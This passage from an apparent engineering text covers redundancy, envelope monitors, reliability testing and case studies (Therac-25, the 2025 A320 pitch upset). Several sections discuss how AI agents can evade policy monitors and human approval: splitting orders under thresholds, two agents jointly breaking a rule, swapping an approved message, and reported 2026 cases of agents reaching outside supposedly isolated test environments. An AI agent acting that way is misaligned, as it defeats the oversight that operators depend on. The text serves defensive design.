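Checks can interfere with each other if any of them corrects actions instead of blocking them. Suppose the support agent tries to order 100 sensors but misreads the unit price as €10 instead of €20. One check corrects prices, and another reduces the quantity to fit a budget of €1,000. If the price check runs first, the budget check cuts the order to 50 sensors. If the budget check runs first, it approves all 100 sensors, and the corrected order then costs €2,000.

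In *One Gate Is Not Enough*, Besanson (2026) tested similar checks in 243 combinations of prices, quantities and budgets. The order of the checks affected the outcome in 86 of them. The remedy is to rerun every check on the corrected action before the agent carries it out. The simulation did not include language models, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often real agents would encounter it. It also confirmed that combining checks does not cover a hazard that no individual check covers.

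### What a policy misses

A policy can miss actions that its author did not model. The policy in Tether's tests allows any action that no rule forbids. Tether cannot follow data through background processes or databases, so Sistla and colleagues also tried a stricter policy that blocks both. This closes a possible way around the policy but also prevents agents from doing legitimate work with a database.

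The envelope also fails if the agent can act without going through the monitor. In 2026, AI agents reached other organisations' systems from test environments that staff had believed were isolated, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and a July report by Anadolu Agency on Anthropic. A designer should therefore enforce the isolation and test it from inside the environment before relying on it.

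A series of individually permitted steps can also be harmful. If orders above €1,000 need approval, the support agent can place 15 orders of €900 each without approval. The policy can prevent this by limiting the total, as the redesigned MCAS does, but the designer has to anticipate each such series.

Two agents can also jointly break a rule that neither breaks alone. In an example from Kaptein and colleagues, a bank must keep information about pending deals away from its traders. An advisory agent reads about a deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent. Each agent stays within its own permissions, so only a policy that covers both agents' histories can detect the problem.

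Some goals cannot be written as rules about actions. A policy can restrict who receives an email, but it cannot check whether the advice in it is correct. An agent that is allowed to edit a program can insert a harmful line without breaking any rule about files or networks. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require a judgement about content, which no formal monitor can provide.

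For such cases, the designer can add a language model that judges content, but this introduces the problem of correlated errors. A short policy program still has an advantage for the rules it can express because, unlike a second language model, it could plausibly be free of faults. Littlewood and Rushby's bound requires this possibility for the simpler channel.

### Human approval

A human reviewer can judge content that a policy program cannot. If the agent and the reviewer must agree before an action goes ahead, the reviewer is a second channel in a two-out-of-two arrangement.

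Review works only if the reviewer judges separately from the agent. A mistake in the agent's summary can mislead both the agent and a reviewer who reads nothing else. The reviewer of an email should therefore see the full text, the real recipient and the record it is based on. People may also share some of models' misconceptions. Spiro found that before the release of ChatGPT, human forecasters' errors varied across subjects in much the same way as the models' errors. However, the comparison covered only five subjects, and the similarity disappeared in later questions.

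Reviewers can also have too much to check. If the support agent makes 10,000 tool calls a day and each takes 30 seconds to review, the reviews take 83 hours a day, enough work for more than ten full-time reviewers. Kaptein and colleagues warn that reviewers under time pressure may approve requests without really checking them, and that an attacker can lead an agent to a harmful request through a series of harmless-looking steps. They support these claims with arguments rather than measurements. Waymo's remote staff faced this kind of overload during the San Francisco power cut.

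Reviewers can come to over-trust an agent even without time pressure. If 1 in 1,000 requests is harmful, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time and rarely has a reason to look more closely. A second reviewer may not help if each relies on the other, as Sagan warned about guards. The designer can estimate how often reviewers miss harmful requests by adding known harmful ones and counting how many they reject.

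The designer can instead make approval a condition in the envelope and require it only for irreversible actions, such as sending an email, making a payment or deleting the only copy of a file. If 2% of the agent's calls are irreversible, the workload falls from 83 hours to 100 minutes a day. The agent can carry out other actions without approval as long as someone can detect and undo mistakes in time. The designer can also make some irreversible actions reversible for a while, for example by having the email program hold each message for ten minutes so that staff can cancel it.

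An approval should apply to one exact action and expire after a set time. If a reviewer approves an email to Anna and the agent then changes the recipient or the text, the program should require a new approval. Otherwise the agent could get approval for a harmless message and send a different one.

The designer must also decide what happens when nobody responds. Waiting is safe for a question about an invoice, but not for a wearer's report that the pump has stopped, because the two-hour limit has already started. For such reports, the policy could let the agent immediately send a fixed reply with the emergency phone number, without approval, and alert a member of staff.

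## Testing the arrangement and keeping it valid

Suppose the pump's designer sends 3,000 dangerous commands to the envelope check, and it blocks every one. A check that missed 1 in 1,000 would have a 5% chance of blocking all 3,000, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The designer can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000, provided the test commands resemble those in real use.

### How far testing can reach

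A system that fails each trial with probability p passes n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives n ≈ 3/p when p is small. For a system that works continuously and fails λ times per hour, the same reasoning gives 3/λ hours of operation without failure.

| Claim | Failure-free test for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10⁻³ per demand | 3,000 demands |
| 10⁻⁴ per demand | 30,000 demands |
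| 10⁻⁵ per hour | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | 3,400 years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 340,000 years |

Running many copies at once saves time. A thousand pumps would complete the 34 years of testing in less than two weeks, but 10,000 flight computers would still need 34 years to support a claim of 10⁻⁹. If one failure occurs, the test has to be more than 50% longer (4.7/p trials in total). If engineers then correct the program, the corrected version is a new program with no test record.

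Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, found no way to avoid the impractically long testing needed to show a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one failure in a billion hours. Reliability growth models predict a program's future failure rate from the lengthening gaps between failures as programmers remove faults, but reaching 10⁻⁹ would require waiting far too long for the rarest faults to appear. Redundancy doesn't avoid the problem either, because engineers cannot simply assume that two channels fail independently, and showing by test that they fail together less than once in a billion hours takes as long as testing a single system to that level.

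Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion from Bayesian statistics in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If an assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees t hours without a failure, the chance of another s hours without one is t/(t + s). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is only 50%. An assessor who expects a million failure-free hours after such a test must have expected roughly that many before it. Littlewood and Strigini also concluded that other evidence, such as a good development process, experience with similar products, diverse versions and formal proof, could not justify a failure rate near 10⁻⁹ per hour, even in combination. An airliner may still meet the target, but tests before it enters service cannot establish that it does.

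The designer can divide the claim so that testing has to support only a modest part of it. In the bound p_A × p_B for a complex channel and a simple one, 3,000 failure-free demands can support a p_A of 10⁻³. Evidence for a p_B of 10⁻², the chance that the simple channel has any fault, has to come mainly from proof and inspection. Testing the product of 10⁻⁵ directly would take 300,000 failure-free demands. The designer also has to argue from the design that the list of hazards is complete and that no common cause defeats both channels, because testing can refute these claims but cannot establish them.

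### Testing redundant channels

In fault injection, engineers deliberately cause a fault, such as a frozen sensor reading, a delayed message, a power cut or a changed bit in memory, and observe the response. This saves them from waiting for the fault to occur on its own. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 hours and the system mishandles at most 1 in 1,000 such faults, the resulting failure rate is at most 10⁻⁷ per hour. Testing that rate directly would take 30 million hours, but 3,000 injected faults are enough to test the 1-in-1,000 limit.

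The test results cover only the faults on the engineers' list, and a fault's timing matters as much as its type. The flight computers on Qantas Flight 72 could ignore a single false spike in sensor data, but not two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. Tests should therefore vary how long each fault lasts, how soon it recurs and what else happens at the same time.

Two tests concern the vote and the handover:

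- *Forced disagreement.* Engineers give one channel a false value and slowly increase the error. The voter should react at the specified difference and after the specified time, and no earlier. They repeat this for each channel.
- *Switchover under load.* Engineers stop the active channel while its processor is busiest and its output is changing fastest. They measure how long the output is wrong or missing and how far the machine moves in that time.

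Some failures stay hidden until the part is needed, so redundant systems need periodic tests. If a part has hidden failures at a rate of λ per hour and engineers test it every T hours, a failure goes undetected for T/2 hours on average. The part is therefore unavailable for about a fraction λT/2 of the time.

Suppose the pump's monitor fails in this way once in 100,000 hours. It is out of action 0.012% of the time if it is tested daily, and 4.4% of the time if it is tested yearly. We said earlier that the monitor fails to block 1 in 1,000 dangerous doses because of a hardware failure. That figure requires a test at least every 200 hours, or about eight days.

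This assumes that the test finds every failure. If it misses 10% of them, those failures remain until someone replaces the pump. Over a four-year life, they disable the monitor for an average of 1.8% of the time, however often the test runs. Making the test more thorough would help far more than running it more often.

With two monitors, the test schedule also affects how likely both are to be out of action at once. If technicians test both at the same time, the average probability of this is (λT)²/3, because both monitors reach their longest time without a test together. Testing them half an interval apart reduces this by 37.5%, to 5(λT)²/24. It also makes a technician less likely to repeat a calibration mistake on both monitors the same day.

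### Testing an envelope

Errors in an envelope program tend to appear at its limits, during mode changes, and when data are missing. The table gives examples for the pump.

| Test | Situation | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The envelope permits 1 unit, and the component requests 0.99, 1.00 and then 1.01 in separate trials | Allow the first two requests and block the third |
| Below zero | The formula gives −0.1 unit | Deliver nothing |
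| Mode change | Exercise mode starts halfway through a dose | Stop and recalculate |
| Late data | A reading arrives an hour late | Reject it |
| Missing data | No reading arrives | Stop dosing and sound the alarm |
| Fallback | The sensor fails in each mode in turn | Sound the alarm early enough in every mode |

The second test matters because, if the program stores doses in hundredths of a unit as an unsigned 16-bit number, a value of −10 becomes 65,526 and the pump permits 655 units.

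The fallback has to work from every mode and during every change between modes. With three modes and six possible reasons to stop, there are 18 cases, and the six possible changes between modes add another 36. Engineers can check the tests by deleting one rule at a time, as Vanit-Anunchai did with his interlocking table. If every test still passes, none of them covers the deleted rule.

Once engineers have proved that the envelope keeps the system safe, the most useful tests check the proof's assumptions. They would measure a car's braking on wet roads with worn tyres, or the largest error and longest delay of the pump's sensor.

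### Records from service

Conditions change after a system enters service, so the operator needs records that reveal when the original evidence no longer applies.

| Record | Change to look for | Possible meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements between channels | A rise | One sensor or channel is drifting |
| | A fall | The channels have become more alike, or the comparison has stopped working |
| Interventions | A rise | The controller is getting worse, or it faces new conditions |
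| | None at all | The monitor may be dead |
| Spurious trips | A rise | A sensor is noisy or a margin is too tight, and staff may start to ignore alarms |
| Time spent near the limits | A rise | The controller is using up the margin, or equipment such as brakes has worn |
| Bypasses | More of them, or longer ones | Staff find the protection obstructive, and the system runs unprotected more often |

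Interventions usually reveal a problem long before accidents do. At the highest rate SIL 1 allows, a pump delivers one overdose in 100,000 hours, but the check blocks a dangerous dose every 100 hours. A thousand pumps would record about 7,200 blocked doses in a month. If these were independent, the monthly total would typically vary by about 85, so a rise of 5%, or 360, would stand out. But blocked doses come in clusters, for example when many wearers exercise on a sunny weekend, so the real variation would be larger.

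One pump's record is much less informative. It would show about seven blocked doses a month, and a month with 14 or more would occur by chance about once in five years, so the manufacturer has to combine the records of all pumps.

A bypass switches a protection off, usually so that technicians can repair or test something without stopping the system. The pump would deliver a dangerous dose every 100 hours without its check, so bypassing the check for just 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year, uses up the entire SIL 1 limit. Each bypass should therefore expire automatically, remain visible to the user and leave a record of who set it and why. Someone should test the protection after switching it back on.

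### How the Therac-25 lost its interlocks

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) left interlocks out of the design of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, at least three of them fatal. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the events in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with a weak electron beam, or fire a beam about 100 times as strong at a metal target to produce X-rays. The strong beam was extremely dangerous if the target was not in place. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and separate circuits that guarded against this whatever the computer did. AECL reused software from its earlier machines in the Therac-25 but did not duplicate all the hardware protection, relying on the software instead.

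In Tyler, Texas, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and changed the entry to electrons within the eight seconds the machine needed to set its magnets. One part of the program registered the change and another did not, so the machine fired the strong beam with no target in place. The January 1987 accident in Yakima, Washington, had a different cause. The program checked the target's position only if a one-byte counter was not zero. It added one to the counter on every pass, so on every 256th pass the counter returned to zero and the program skipped the check.

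The Therac-20 software also contained the fault behind the Tyler accidents. At the University of Chicago, fuses blew on a Therac-20 whenever a new group of students started using it, because the students typed unusual entries. Hardware interlocks were stopping the dangerous beam, but a physicist there traced the blown fuses to the program only after the Tyler accidents. Because the interlocks had made the software's errors harmless, its apparent reliability on the older machine was no evidence that it would be safe without them.

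AECL also relied on numbers that no test could support. Its 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and gave the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy as 10⁻¹¹, without justification. If this was the probability per treatment, supporting it would have taken 300 billion treatments without a failure. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL could not reproduce the fault. It suspected a switch, changed the design and claimed that the machine was at least 100,000 times safer, but more overdoses followed. AECL's eventual corrections included independent hardware to shut off the beam.

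### The A320 event of 30 October 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was flying from Cancún to Newark on autopilot, at 35,000 feet in smooth air, when its nose suddenly dropped. The plane lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. These details come from US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report ENG26LA004, as reproduced by the unofficial archive NTSB Reports (2025).

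The A320 has two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs). AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset* quotes the airline's fault report, which records a pitch fault in ELAC 2 and identifies that computer as the cause, based on flight recorder data. According to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, the aircraft pitched down for four to five seconds, probably while one ELAC was taking over from the other, before the autopilot corrected it.

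Investigators have not publicly established whether the faulty computer moved the elevators before it lost control of them or whether the handover itself caused the movement. In either case, the redundancy kept the aircraft flying but did not prevent a brief wrong movement. The system would have passed a test that only checked whether the second computer took over, so engineers should also measure how far the machine moves.

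The computer was running software version L104. Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) had offered L104 to airlines as a safety improvement. This version limited how far pilots could raise the nose in alternate law and kept the envelope protections available after certain double failures that would otherwise have switched them off.

Airbus (2025) said in a statement on 28 November that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. A single high-energy particle can change a 0 to a 1 in a computer's memory, which engineers call a single event upset. SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, by a Belgian space-weather centre, reports that Airbus tested many possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft parts and ruled out all but this one. The centre adds that no burst of solar protons was under way on the day of the upset, so a cosmic ray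 from outside the solar system is more likely. ICAO's *Responding to Space Weather (Solar Radiation) Vulnerability* (2025) states instead that solar radiation was elevated, but gives no measurements. The NTSB report names only a concern with the ELAC's software design as a possible contributing factor.

Software can limit the damage when a particle corrupts data. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, describes how his team protected the Airbus A380's landing gear software. The program kept three copies of all critical data, one of them with every 0 and 1 reversed. If a particle changed one copy, the program restored it from the others and recorded the event. Ladkin (2025), in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, could at first see only one way new software could make a computer more vulnerable, by removing such protective code. Daniels suspects, though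 he calls this a guess, that L104 added a function that the other channels did not cross-check and that had too little protection of its own.

Bit changes are common enough to belong in every fault injection test. Experts cited by SIDC said they could have reached about 60 per hour per gigabyte of aircraft memory during a solar storm two weeks after the JetBlue flight. At that rate, a computer with one megabyte of memory would have a bit change about every 17 hours.

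On 28 November, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ordered airlines to replace software version L104 with the earlier L103+ before the next flight. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* (2026), which superseded this order in July, warns that in the worst case an uncommanded elevator movement could overload the aircraft's structure. Airbus (2025) reported that about 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected and that fewer than 100 still needed the change by 1 December. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates three hours of work per aircraft. CTV News' *Europe's Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight control incident* reported that about two-thirds of the affected aircraft needed only a brief grounding to return to the earlier software.

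Going back to L103+ was probably the fastest safe remedy, because it already had approval and a service record, while a corrected version of L104 would have needed new development and testing. The airlines lost the new protections, but these mattered only after other failures, whereas the fault could move the elevators in normal flight. The July directive also accepts later versions except L104. Other operators can use this remedy only if they keep the previous version ready to install, along with its test results and a list of the version each machine runs.

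### Updating a machine-learning component

Developers may replace a machine-learning model several times a year, and each replacement affects redundancy and envelopes differently.

A measurement of independence applies only to the pair of models tested. Suppose two of the pump's channels each command a dangerous dose in 1 of 1,000 decisions and share 10% of these errors, so both go wrong together in 1 of 10,000. The manufacturer then installs new models that each fail half as often but share 40% of their errors. Both now go wrong together in 2 of 10,000 decisions, twice as often as before. This could happen in practice, because Kim and colleagues found that more accurate language models share more of their wrong answers. The designer therefore has to measure shared failures again after every update, even if only one channel changes.

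An envelope's proof remains valid after the update if it doesn't depend on any assumption about the model, as in the Simplex architecture. The pump's check blocks every dose above the limit, whether the command comes from the old model, comes from the new one or is random.

| Change | Evidence to renew | Evidence that remains valid |
|---|---|---|
| New model in one channel | The channel's failure rate and the shared failures | Proof of the envelope |
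| New sensor | Its largest error, its delay and the failures it shares with other sensors | Proof of the formula, if the new values stay within the assumed limits |
| New version of the check | Proof of the program and all envelope tests | Shared failures of the channels |
| New tool for an AI agent | List of hazards and the policy | Proofs about the existing tools, if the new one cannot bypass the monitor |

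The overall failure rate still depends on the model. If the new model commands dangerous doses ten times as often, the bound p_A × p_B rises tenfold even though the proof remains valid. The designer also has to retest the connection between the two parts, because the new model may respond more slowly or output doses in different units.

The proof no longer holds if the model supplies the state that the envelope relies on. For example, an update to the pump's light-based sensor can increase its largest error beyond the margin in the formula. For AI agents, the designer must also retest the isolation, because a more capable model may bypass the monitor in a way that the old model did not.

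A supplier that hosts a model on its own computers may change it without telling the developers who use it. Those developers should require a fixed version in the contract and run the same set of known cases every day. If the answers change more than they normally do between runs, the developers should treat the model as new until they have counted its shared failures.
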